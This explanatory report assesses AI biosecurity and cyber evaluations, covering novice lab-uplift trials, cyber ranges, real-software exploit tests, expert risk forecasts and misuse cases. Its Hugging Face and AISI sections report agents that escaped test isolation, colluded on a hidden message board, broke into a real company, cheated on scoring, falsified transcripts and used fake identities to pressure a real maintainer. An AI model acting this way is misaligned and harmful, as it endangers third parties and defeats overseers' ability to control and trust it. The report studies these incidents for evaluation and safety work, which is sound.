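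### Why desk work and bench work gave different results

The two larger trials used many of the same models, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the difference in their results probably has more to do with the tasks and participants than with the AI.

U differs between the two tasks partly because the baseline success rates were so different. More than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, so U could not exceed about 1.8 on that task. Unaided novices got only about 5% of the desk questions right, so U could be much higher there. The two results are close when measured in percentage points, with a difference of 13.5 for cell culture and about 12 for the desk questions.

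This doesn't explain the results for cloning or the core sequence, where the internet group also did badly and AI gave no detectable advantage. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the questions in tests such as VCT. Each question therefore already contains the relevant details in the right technical language. A novice in the lab has to notice which details matter, describe them to the model and then judge the reply.

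Participants may also not have used the models well. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph would have been an obvious way to ask what had gone wrong. But participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture, so more use alone would probably not have helped.

The most common explanation is that lab work depends on tacit knowledge. Written advice may be a poor way to teach someone to keep a sample free of contamination or to see whether cells look healthy. Hong and colleagues report some evidence for this. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because they could watch someone do the work. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

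### What the transcripts showed about cloning

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND offered a different explanation for part of the result: the models had often given bad advice. They studied the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks, concentrating on the cloning task (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*).

Before any laboratory work on this task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and a suitable method for joining them. A model should help most with this kind of problem, because participants could do all of it at a computer.

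Rodriguez and colleagues checked the notebooks to see what people had used in their last attempt. They found that 27 had used a wrong combination of DNA pieces, and another four had the right pieces but the wrong method. The original analysis had suggested that almost everyone had a workable plan and then failed in the lab, because 56 of the 60 people who requested materials appeared to have requested the right ones. But many of them had ordered several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right.

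| Stage of the cloning task | People in the AI group | Share of those at the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 | |
| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 | 55% |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 | 88% |
| Succeeded | 12 | 41% |

The original count was 12 successes among 56 people with the right materials (21%), while the new count was 12 among 29 people with a workable plan (41%). The hands-on work was therefore probably a smaller obstacle than it had seemed. The 41% is likely somewhat too high for novices in general, because people who found the right plan may also have been more careful at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know how the others would have done with a correct plan.

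By a rough calculation, bad plans and problems with laboratory work prevented similar numbers of successes. If all 60 people who requested materials had followed a correct plan, and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. If instead everyone with a correct plan had done the laboratory work perfectly, 29 would have completed it. Neither bad advice nor a lack of tacit knowledge therefore explains the failures by itself.

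Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly written prompts much better than the 2025 models did. They expect that trials with newer models could find more uplift. This is plausible, since novices need less skill at writing prompts when a model can answer vague questions well.

To find out whether better advice changes the result, researchers would have to run a new trial, giving the new models to new novices and counting how many finish. Even correct plans led to success less than half the time, and people may ignore good advice or avoid one mistake only to fail at the next step.

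Newer models' laboratory advice is still imperfect. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 149 changes that scientists had made to published protocols during real experiments. The best model, Claude Opus 5, earned 59.2% of the available marks, and the others earned between 34.1% and 47.1%. These scores suggest that a novice whose experiment differs from the published version may still get bad advice. They don't contradict the SecureBio and RAND finding, because adapting a protocol is harder than following one.

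### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Shortly before the reanalysis appeared, SecureBio argued more broadly that people rely too much on inexperience as a barrier to biological weapons. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) object that “tacit knowledge” can mean very different things: unwritten expert judgement, manual and visual skill, or knowledge spread across a team.

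Jia and colleagues think it is more useful to ask how long each skill takes to learn. By their estimate, a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with a supervisor or weeks without one. Learning to run a long protocol reliably and recognise common failures takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a protocol or diagnose a failure that nobody has described can take years. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, so the difficulty of becoming an expert offers little protection.

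To show how many people acquire these skills, they cite the roughly 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that US institutions awarded in 2022, as well as school students and amateurs who engineer bacteria. This is good evidence that the skills are common, but students usually have teachers and a working laboratory, so it is weaker evidence that an isolated novice could learn them.

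The Active Site trial is better evidence on that question. With no teacher and no AI, 55% of the internet group learned to keep human cells growing to the required standard. Hong and colleagues note that people had expected this task to be difficult because scientists traditionally learn it from a mentor. The result supports Jia and colleagues' view that novices can learn at least some laboratory skills quickly.

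Romero-Severson and colleagues, by contrast, regard the skill needed to carry out complex protocols as one of the main barriers to making a biological weapon, and they stress that a dangerous project is much harder to execute than to describe. The trial also supports their view. Of the 29 people in the AI group who had a workable plan for cloning, 17 failed despite unlimited attempts over eight weeks. Only nine of the 153 participants completed all three core tasks.

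Brent and McKelvey (2025) go further than Jia and colleagues, arguing in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. They base this on examples of what models can explain. The Active Site trial is a reason to be cautious about that inference, because good explanations of individual tasks did not reliably lead to finished work, at least for novices using 2025 models.

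Some of the disagreement is about time. A determined person with two years might get past a barrier that stops most people for eight weeks, and Jia and colleagues' estimates imply that many novices would not succeed within the trial's 156 hours. A longer trial could measure how many participants would succeed with twice as much time.

The harder disagreement is over which skills an attacker needs. The cell culture result is alarming if Jia and colleagues are right that basic skills are enough, but if a real project also requires someone to diagnose unfamiliar failures, most of the participants were nowhere near ready. Trials with harmless tasks can't settle this, so the judgement has to come from people who know the dangerous procedures, and outsiders will have trouble checking it.

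### The cost and delay of a trial

A new trial would settle more than another reanalysis, but it would take a long time. METR, whose researcher Luca Righetti was a senior author on the Active Site study, has published lessons from running it. That study needed four people's full attention for more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. The results appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session. Companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

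Money was less of a problem. The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. METR estimates that the benchmarks LAB-Bench and VCT cost $2.9 million and $0.4 million respectively. Developers can rerun a benchmark on each new model, but it becomes much less useful for ruling out danger once models outscore experts. METR thinks the main shortage is of people who can organise novice trials well.

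METR therefore proposes trials about every six months, each covering several models. Between trials, developers would keep relying on benchmarks, and each trial would show how far the benchmarks could be trusted. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model is fairly cheap. But each added model needs enough participants to give a clear result, and the Active Site trial had too few to give one for even a single comparison.

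Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest getting more from each trial by identifying the exact moments when AI helped or misled people and turning them into questions for later models. The SecureBio and RAND reanalysis does something close to this for cloning. Such a test would be quick to repeat and more clearly linked to laboratory work than a quiz, but researchers would occasionally need to run new trials to check that better answers still lead to better work.

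The next trials will probably also need expert participants. METR recommends starting work on such trials now, since helping a skilled team design something new is a separate threat from helping a novice follow known steps. These trials will be harder to run because experts are harder to recruit, success at original research is harder to define, and the work may be more sensitive.

METR also cautions that trials may underestimate what AI can do outside the laboratory, because participants can be slow to learn how to use it and better tools may appear months after a model's release. It advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)*, a newsletter, relays a related argument that missing a real biological risk does far more harm than raising a false alarm, so waiting for the certainty of a full trial carries its own risk. The argument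 is more persuasive for safeguards that a company can later relax than for permanent restrictions on useful research.

The six-month schedule also depends on the developer being able to reverse a release. If a trial finds that a model on a company's own servers is more dangerous than expected, the company can tighten its safeguards the same week. It can't do that once people have downloaded the model's weights. Trials of open-weight models would therefore have to come before release, which few developers' schedules would currently allow.

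## Hacking exercises compared with real attacks

Hacking exercises avoid most of this delay. Nearly every step of an attack happens on a computer, so a model can attempt the whole task alone while evaluators see how far it gets. The exercises test what a model can do, unlike WMDP's cybersecurity questions, which test recall.

### From single puzzles to whole networks

The simplest exercise is a capture-the-flag puzzle. The evaluator hides a piece of text, the flag, in a system with a weakness, and the model has to find and exploit the weakness to get the flag. Developers sometimes also train a model on such puzzles to measure the best it can do.

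A model either finds the flag or doesn't, but its score also depends on how attempts are counted. Most evaluators report the average success rate of a single attempt, while OpenAI has counted a puzzle as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 12 tries, according to the appendix of Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). A puzzle that a model solves 10% of the time would score an average of 10% under the first method and 72% (1 − 0.9¹²) under the second. The second method is closer to the position of an attacker who can keep trying.

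AISI began in 2023 by questioning models in chat, then moved on to puzzles and later to practice networks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. No model could solve AISI's expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model available only to selected organisations, solved them 73% of the time.

A practice network, or cyber range, is a simulated network of several computers with weaknesses arranged in a sequence. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network and has 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking over all of it. The Decoder reports that it has about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. A second range, "Cooling Tower", includes the kind of system that runs industrial equipment. AISI scores a model by the average number of steps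 it completes and by how often it completes them all.

The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and never finished Cooling Tower. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. These rates are imprecise because each is based on only ten attempts. A result of 3 out of 10 is compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%.

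Long sequences also magnify small differences in reliability. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, finishing 30% of the time would require 96.3% success at each step, and finishing 60% of the time would require 98.4%. At those per-step rates, an attack three times as long would succeed about 3% and 22% of the time. On a test made of short puzzles, the two rates would produce nearly the same scores.

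AISI also estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks, which take experts at least eight hours, on every attempt.

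The model did so with a deliberately small limit on how much text it could read and write. AISI keeps the limit because success rates without it are too high to calculate a length. The limit makes sense for comparing models over time, but attackers don't have to observe it, so the resulting figures are unsuitable for ruling out danger.

### What a practice network leaves out

The designers of a cyber range guarantee that there is a way through it. AISI also chooses the target and starts the model inside the network. A real attacker has to pick a victim and break into its network, and may find no usable weakness.

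AISI's ranges have no live defenders or defensive software, and a model isn't penalised for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended business networks once it has access. AISI can't say whether the model could attack well-defended networks, and is building ranges with active defences to find out.

A real attack can be easier than an exercise because the attacker can choose the target. Suppose that one organisation in 100 is as weakly defended as the practice network. An attacker who gained access to 500 organisations would find about five like it, and an agent that succeeds 30% of the time would take over one or two of them. Success on an undefended practice network is therefore fairly good evidence that an agent threatens some organisations, though only weak evidence that it threatens a bank with a good security team.

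### Testing models on real software

Evaluators can test hacking ability much more directly than biological ability. They can install a real product on their own computer, let a model search for unknown flaws, confirm that an attack works and report the flaw to the product's maker, who can fix it. This covers a large part of a real attack and can be done without harming anyone. A biologist can't safely make a dangerous pathogen to see whether a model's instructions work, and an accident couldn't be fixed the way a software flaw can.

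Real software therefore offers a way to test Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview was a leap in both finding and exploiting flaws. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June 2026 and reached different conclusions about the two abilities.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index of exploitation ability. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Mythos Preview's lead over the trend seems real, but its lead over GPT-5.5 is less certain because the intervals overlap. Epoch AI still considers Mythos Preview much better at exploitation.

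Strong models had saturated every public benchmark for finding flaws in source code, so Epoch AI used public records to count serious flaws at 21 organisations, including users of Mythos Preview. The count was 2.4 times the 2025 baseline in April and 3.6 times in May.

That apparently large improvement may be partly due to more searching, which finds more flaws even if the model is no better. Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models to secure important software. The security startup AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, though recognising a known flaw is probably easier than finding it in a large program.

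Reports from people who used the model are also mixed:

- Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated it as good as elite security researchers, but said it found no new classes of flaw.
- Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that frontier models did a year's worth of security testing in less than three weeks.
- The maintainers of curl, a widely used code library, got one minor flaw and four false alarms. Their lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model went further than earlier tools.

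Curl was a good test of whether Mythos Preview could find flaws that other tools had missed. The result is less informative about ordinary software, because curl is one of the most heavily checked programs and may have had few flaws left to find.

Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models were too. Its advantage may have been that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. This could matter a great deal in practice, because somebody has to check every report. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that, according to early users, people still had to direct the models and check their work.

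A model's ability to find flaws can improve separately from its ability to exploit them. Anthropic reported in July that Claude Opus 5 had become better at identifying flaws but remained substantially behind Claude Mythos 5 at exploiting them. A benchmark that tests exploitation is therefore a poor measure of how well a model finds flaws.

### The same two models on puzzles and real products

Comparing two models on the same targets avoids much of the uncertainty about spending. The security company Irregular did this with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra. One of its tests, FrontierCyber, uses current software and hardware with no planted flaws. The model gets a goal, such as running its own code on the target, and has to find a way to achieve it. The table gives average success rates from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, except in the last row, which gives the share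 of challenges solved.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: attacking simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Puzzles: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Puzzles: evasion | 51% | 52% |
| Long attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Real products with no planted flaws | 15% | 38% |

The puzzles made both models look far more capable than they were on real products and hid most of the difference between them. GPT-5.6 Sol was already close to the maximum score on two kinds of puzzle, so GPT-6 Astra had little room to do better. On real products, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34.

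GPT-6 Astra found several previously unknown flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, including some in widely used software and mobile systems. Its successful runs would also have cost much less at the same price per unit of text. These results are better evidence of progress in finding flaws than the public records are, but they don't establish how good Mythos Preview was.

Evasion scores barely changed. Evasion is probably the most relevant of these skills against live defenders, so the progress on undefended ranges may not carry over to well-defended networks. But Irregular used only 22 puzzles across all three categories, so the evasion scores come from few tasks.

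Irregular also grouped the real products by predicted difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones. People evidently can't reliably predict which tasks will be difficult for a model, which weakens any argument that a model can't do a hard task because it failed an easier one. Neither model solved a challenge in the top category, "Elite".

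The age of a flaw matters too. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in a browser component, but 39% on a version labelled June–August 2026, according to OpenAI figures reproduced in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer flaws may be harder, but older flaws are also more likely to appear in a model's training data, along with explanations of how they work.

Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI at first could not rule out the Critical threshold for GPT-6 Astra, but by the time it released the model in September, it said the model had reached it. The threshold concerns attacks on hardened targets, yet Irregular saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened" ones. Both can be right if OpenAI's definition includes systems that are well protected but not among the best protected, so whether the model reached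 the threshold depends partly on what counts as hardened.

Testing on real products carries some risk. Irregular is reporting the flaws to the companies and groups responsible and withholding technical details, because some may still be present in products that people use. The test records contain a working attack until users install a fix. A product on an evaluator's own computer also still has no staff defending it. A test closer to a real attack would need a live network and its owner's permission. AISI plans to track how AI-assisted tests of that kind perform.

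### The break-in at Hugging Face

All of these tests rely on the model attacking only its assigned target. In July 2026, while OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 known flaws in real software, its agents escaped the exercise and broke into Hugging Face.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another communicated on an unsanctioned message board. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

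Many of the agents had tasks they couldn't complete. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the targets are impossible to exploit through the specified flaw. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and that these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Removing every unsolved task would eliminate the impossible ones, but also the hardest solvable ones, which are the most useful for measuring stronger models. It would be better to let an agent stop and report that a task seems impossible, and to give it credit when it is right. OpenAI says it is now training models to do this.

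The two accounts differ somewhat on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says a main reason was to look up solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. In a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack, about 60 mainly wanted to learn about the scoring, and about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' work. These numbers are rough because an AI model classified the motives and the researchers didn't have time to check the results closely.

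After reading the published description of ExploitGym, the agents also wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's version checked only whether the flag was correct. Most of the agents had already got the correct flag by cheating, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

A scorer that checks only the flag also makes the results hard to trust. OpenAI's models had given correct answers to 700 of the tasks (78%) at least once, but the developers think only 60–70% can be exploited as intended. That estimate may be too low, or some of the correct answers may have come from shortcuts. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability.

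Reviewing the agents' actions would help only if the record of them is reliable. Wijk and colleagues found signs that agents had falsified parts of at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, mostly in small trials. Evaluators therefore need to keep a separate record that the agent can't access.

OpenAI ran this test without its usual safeguards or its monitoring of the models' reasoning. It says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be somewhat optimistic, since the company has improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. Evaluators have good reason to turn off refusals when they want to measure a model's full ability, but they have much less reason to turn off monitoring, which can be done without making the model less capable.

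The incident also provided a kind of evidence that no exercise had. ExploitGym was meant to score each agent working alone, but hundreds of agents pooled their work against a real company, Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone.

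The model behind most of the attack was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had placed at the High level rather than Critical. Testing agents one at a time could seriously underestimate what they can do together.

### When a practice attack reached real people

AISI gave the agents in its July test internet access, so they didn't have to break out. It wanted them to be able to download tools and work under the conditions a capable attacker would have. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

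AISI ran seven models on two ranges. According to AISI, Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. The actions occurred in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs and 1 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. These rates may not be typical even of the same test, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on the public internet that later agents found and used.

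As at OpenAI, some agents faced a task that seemed impossible. Mistakes in some of AISI's instructions led them to believe that they could succeed only by going beyond the exercise. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the information they needed, so correcting the instructions would not have prevented all of the misbehavior.

*Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (iTnews) reports that one agent reasoned that GitHub, which hosts the open-source project, was probably real, but still treated the developers there as part of the test. This reasoning is particularly worrying for anyone who relies on telling models that they are in a simulation.

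Anthropic has disclosed four other incidents in which the description of the test was false. In an outside partner's hacking tests, Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. In its September system card, Anthropic raised its assessment of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after recent incidents in hacking tests.

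Evaluators therefore have to check the boundary themselves before a test and enforce it with technical controls. AISI now requires a specific justification for giving agents internet access. It is also adding finer controls on what agents can reach and live monitoring that can block actions outside the exercise. In July it had only general security monitoring, which detected unusual traffic only after the agent had contacted real people.

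These controls will make some tests less realistic, since a real attacker can use the whole internet. But evaluators can simulate some of what the controls block, including people. In September, AISI reported a simulated version of the open-source attack, in which GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

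## Expert forecasts and recorded misuse

Real computer break-ins are common enough for evaluators to compare hacking exercises with them. Large biological attacks are so rare that researchers need other ways to connect a test score to harm. Some ask experts how dangerous a model with a given score would be. AI companies can also look at what people try to do with their models.

### What experts thought a test score would mean

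The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments). Respondents estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and then how 13 hypothetical AI abilities would change that chance.

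The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year, or about one such epidemic every 330 years. The median estimate rose to 1.5%, or about one every 67 years, when experts were asked to assume that an AI matched a top team of virologists on VCT in early 2026. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

Most respondents didn't expect an AI to match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, this means the median expert's estimate for 2028 should have been 1.5%.

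That reading assumes that the skill VCT measures would cause the extra risk. But a forecaster told to imagine AI matching virologists years ahead of schedule would also expect models to be much better in general by 2028. The fivefold increase probably includes risk from that general improvement too, and the survey question can't separate the two sources of risk.

The experts' other answers are also hard to reconcile with the 1.5%. When they assumed that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus, their median estimate was 1.25%. That ability is much closer to a weapon than a good score on a written test is, so their estimate should have been much higher. They may have assumed that a model with the score would also give people the practical ability. They thought safeguards could remove most of the danger, and their estimate fell to 0.4% when they also assumed that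 AI companies made their safeguards harder to bypass and the law required makers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a later survey, which the same institute began after o3 had matched the virologists. It covered 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The respondents' median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the survey also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. The two surveys had different samples, so the comparison doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. But the median was no higher than the old baseline, even after the event that was expected to raise the risk fivefold.

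Respondents also disagreed widely, which the median does not show. In the later survey, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high.

### Forecasts for the Active Site trial

Nobody can yet check those estimates for 2028, but the same respondents also predicted how many novices would complete all three core tasks in the Active Site trial. The table shows the median forecasts, with the uplift ratio, U, in the last column.

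| | Without AI | With AI | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Observed in the trial | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The forecast for novices without AI was a little high but could easily have been right. If the true rate had been 12%, about 9 of the 76 people would have finished on average, and the chance of seeing the observed 5 or fewer would have been about 9%. The forecast for novices with AI was clearly too high. At a true rate of 27%, about 21 of the 77 would have finished on average, and the chance of seeing the observed 4 or fewer would have been about one in a million.

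The trial shows that the experts expected far too many successes with AI, but it can't rule out the relative benefit they expected. Their forecasts imply that AI would slightly more than double the completion rate, which is inside the 95% interval that Hong and colleagues reported for the ratio between the groups.

Virologists were furthest off in both columns, perhaps because work that is routine for them is much harder for a beginner. They also expected the smallest relative benefit from AI, and their implied ratio of 1.3 is almost the same as the 1.32 that Hong and colleagues later estimated from all the tasks together. The match could be luck, since there were only 17 virologists, and Parry and colleagues warn that the differences between the groups of forecasters are noisy.

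Superforecasters did best on this trial, but they have done worse than specialists at predicting AI test scores. In an earlier tournament, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that AI later made on four benchmarks, while specialists gave it 24.6%.

Predicting the danger from AI requires forecasting both when models will reach a score and what people will then be able to do. Models reached the VCT score years earlier than most experts in these surveys expected, but then helped novices in the laboratory less than expected. These two errors could partly cancel in an overall estimate of risk, so the estimate could be about right even if both forecasts were wrong.

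After learning the trial's result, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change makes sense, because a trial of mid-2025 models is limited evidence about the models available in 2028.

Respondents also considered a hypothetical repeat of the laboratory trial in which 25% of people with AI finished, compared with 5% without it. That result would raise their median estimate to 0.7%, roughly doubling it, whereas a good score on VCT had multiplied the estimate by five in the first survey. If anything, the laboratory result should count for more than the VCT score, since it is closer to the target task.

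The forecasters expected 7% of novices with AI to finish if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These forecasts are useful because repeating the trial would test them. The 2026 forecast may well be too low, because SecureBio and RAND found that newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back.

### Five cases from Anthropic

With evidence from real use, researchers don't have to guess what people will ask for. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. The company said that, as far as it knew, no other company had published such evidence from its own platform.

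| Research | What the scientists sought or got from Claude | What Anthropic's filters did |
|---|---|---|
| Making a mosquito-borne virus more harmful, at a military research institute | Help with a grant application, and later with editing research documents | Blocked the grant requests |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Weeks of help with planning, data analysis and writing | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
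| How relatives of the smallpox virus evade the immune system | A complete grant application in about an hour | Allowed it, as the stated aim was to weaken the virus |
| A catalogue of venom molecules, with software to optimise them | Help building both, with painkillers as a stated goal | Mostly allowed it |
| Redesigning toxins by computer for a national programme | Help with the research and with deliberately vague progress reports | Mostly allowed it |

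In every case, the users had evaded the controls that keep people in certain countries from using Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts it linked to the cases but withheld the names of the institutions and countries. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm.

The cases show who asked for help and what they wanted, which no proxy task can show. The people were working scientists, some with state funding, who mostly wanted help with planning, analysis and writing. By contrast, much of the public evidence on uplift concerns novices.

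Novices may be trying even if these cases don't show it. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, and it designed its filters mainly to keep novices from learning how to make known weapons. A novice whose first question the filters blocked would probably not be notable enough to include.

The cases also can't show whether Claude made a difference, because there is no comparison group. A scientist with access to a high-containment laboratory could presumably have written the grant application without AI. Claude may have saved weeks of work or only produced a draft that the scientist then rewrote. In the first of the cases, the platform that connected the researchers to Claude began sending sensitive questions to a more permissive model, so even a refusal doesn't show what they would have done without AI.

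Anthropic judged that the help in the bird flu case was mostly clerical and the uplift limited. It noted that this fitted its understanding of what the two models involved could do. That understanding presumably comes partly from evaluations, and if so, the case is not an independent check on those evaluations.

The five cases don't indicate how common such work is, either. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and Anthropic didn't say how many were worrying. Estimating the total would require knowing what share of cases the company detects. Ten detected cases would mean 20 in total if it catches half, but 1,000 if it catches 1%. Some of the traffic in the first case went through a service that keeps no record of conversations, and no company can monitor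 a model that people run on their own computers.

### What the cases mean

Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that two former US officials who read Anthropic's findings before publication were alarmed. Andrew Weber, who oversaw nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes at the Pentagon, called the cases "chilling examples" of state weapons developers using AI. Susan Monarez, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, saw the findings as real-world evidence that bad actors were covertly using AI to improve their chances of building dangerous pathogens.

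Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, quotes more sceptical experts. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, said it was impossible to determine whether or how the research was related to a weapons programme. The pathogens already cause disease in parts of the world, and armed forces, including those of the United States, study infections to protect their troops. He accepted that secrecy can be a sign of a weapons programme, but said it could also mean that scientists wanted the best tools available. An unnamed expert also thought the cases were compatible with legitimate research.

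The sceptics' reading fits the published evidence better. Anthropic blocks everyone in the countries concerned, so an honest scientist there would also have to use a disguised connection or a reseller. The deliberately vague progress reports are harder to explain, although a defensive programme might also keep its work secret. Weber's description goes further than Anthropic's. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company didn't know whether the chikungunya research, the first of the five cases, was meant for weapons.

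Some of the danger doesn't depend on intent. An enhanced virus could escape from the laboratory of a scientist who only wanted to make a vaccine, and Parry and colleagues counted such accidents as human-caused outbreaks. AI that speeds up this kind of research could therefore raise the risk the forecasters estimated even if every scientist in Anthropic's cases was honest.

*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the Institute for Security and Technology surveyed over 100 national security specialists. Of these, 70% said that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. They thought the chief threat was that AI would lower the barrier for less-skilled actors and states. Anthropic's cases do little to test this fear because they involve trained researchers.

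### No catastrophe to check against

Researchers normally validate a proxy by comparing its scores with the outcome it is supposed to predict. Doctors discovered that the heart drugs in the CAST trial were dangerous by counting deaths. But according to The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), the world has had no major biological catastrophe since 1970, only a few dozen fairly small attacks. If the outcome is "no catastrophe" for every model tested, its correlation with any test score is undefined, so researchers can't use the record to tell a good proxy from a useless one.

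Data on small biological attacks don't make up for the lack of data on large ones. There have been few small attacks in more than fifty years, and capable AI models existed for only the last few of those years. An attacker who can contaminate some letters may also face quite different obstacles from one trying to start an epidemic.

Waiting for more data would take far too long. Suppose one expert puts the yearly risk at 0.3% and another puts it at 1.5%. The chance of ten years without an epidemic is 97% if the first is right (0.997¹⁰) and 86% if the second is right (0.985¹⁰). Ten quiet years would therefore favour the lower estimate by only 1.13 to 1. For quiet years to favour it by 20 to 1, there would have to be about 250 of them:

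(0.997/0.985)ⁿ = 20, so n ≈ 247

Even this assumes a constant risk, but developers release stronger models every few months. A single epidemic would be more informative, favouring the higher estimate by 5 to 1, but investigators would still have to find out whether people had caused it and whether AI had helped.

Without data on outcomes, developers rely on judgement. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) treats a formula that converts AI ability directly into risk as desirable, but uses experts to estimate the effect of each level of ability. An outside *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agreed with Anthropic that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but objected that the decision depended too much on subjective evaluations by a few experts.

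Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) discussed using language models to simulate experts, because experts are scarce and expensive. The paper describes checking the simulated experts' estimates against real outcomes as a key unresolved challenge. It adds that human experts' estimates are also an uncertain standard for comparison, because groups of experts disagree.

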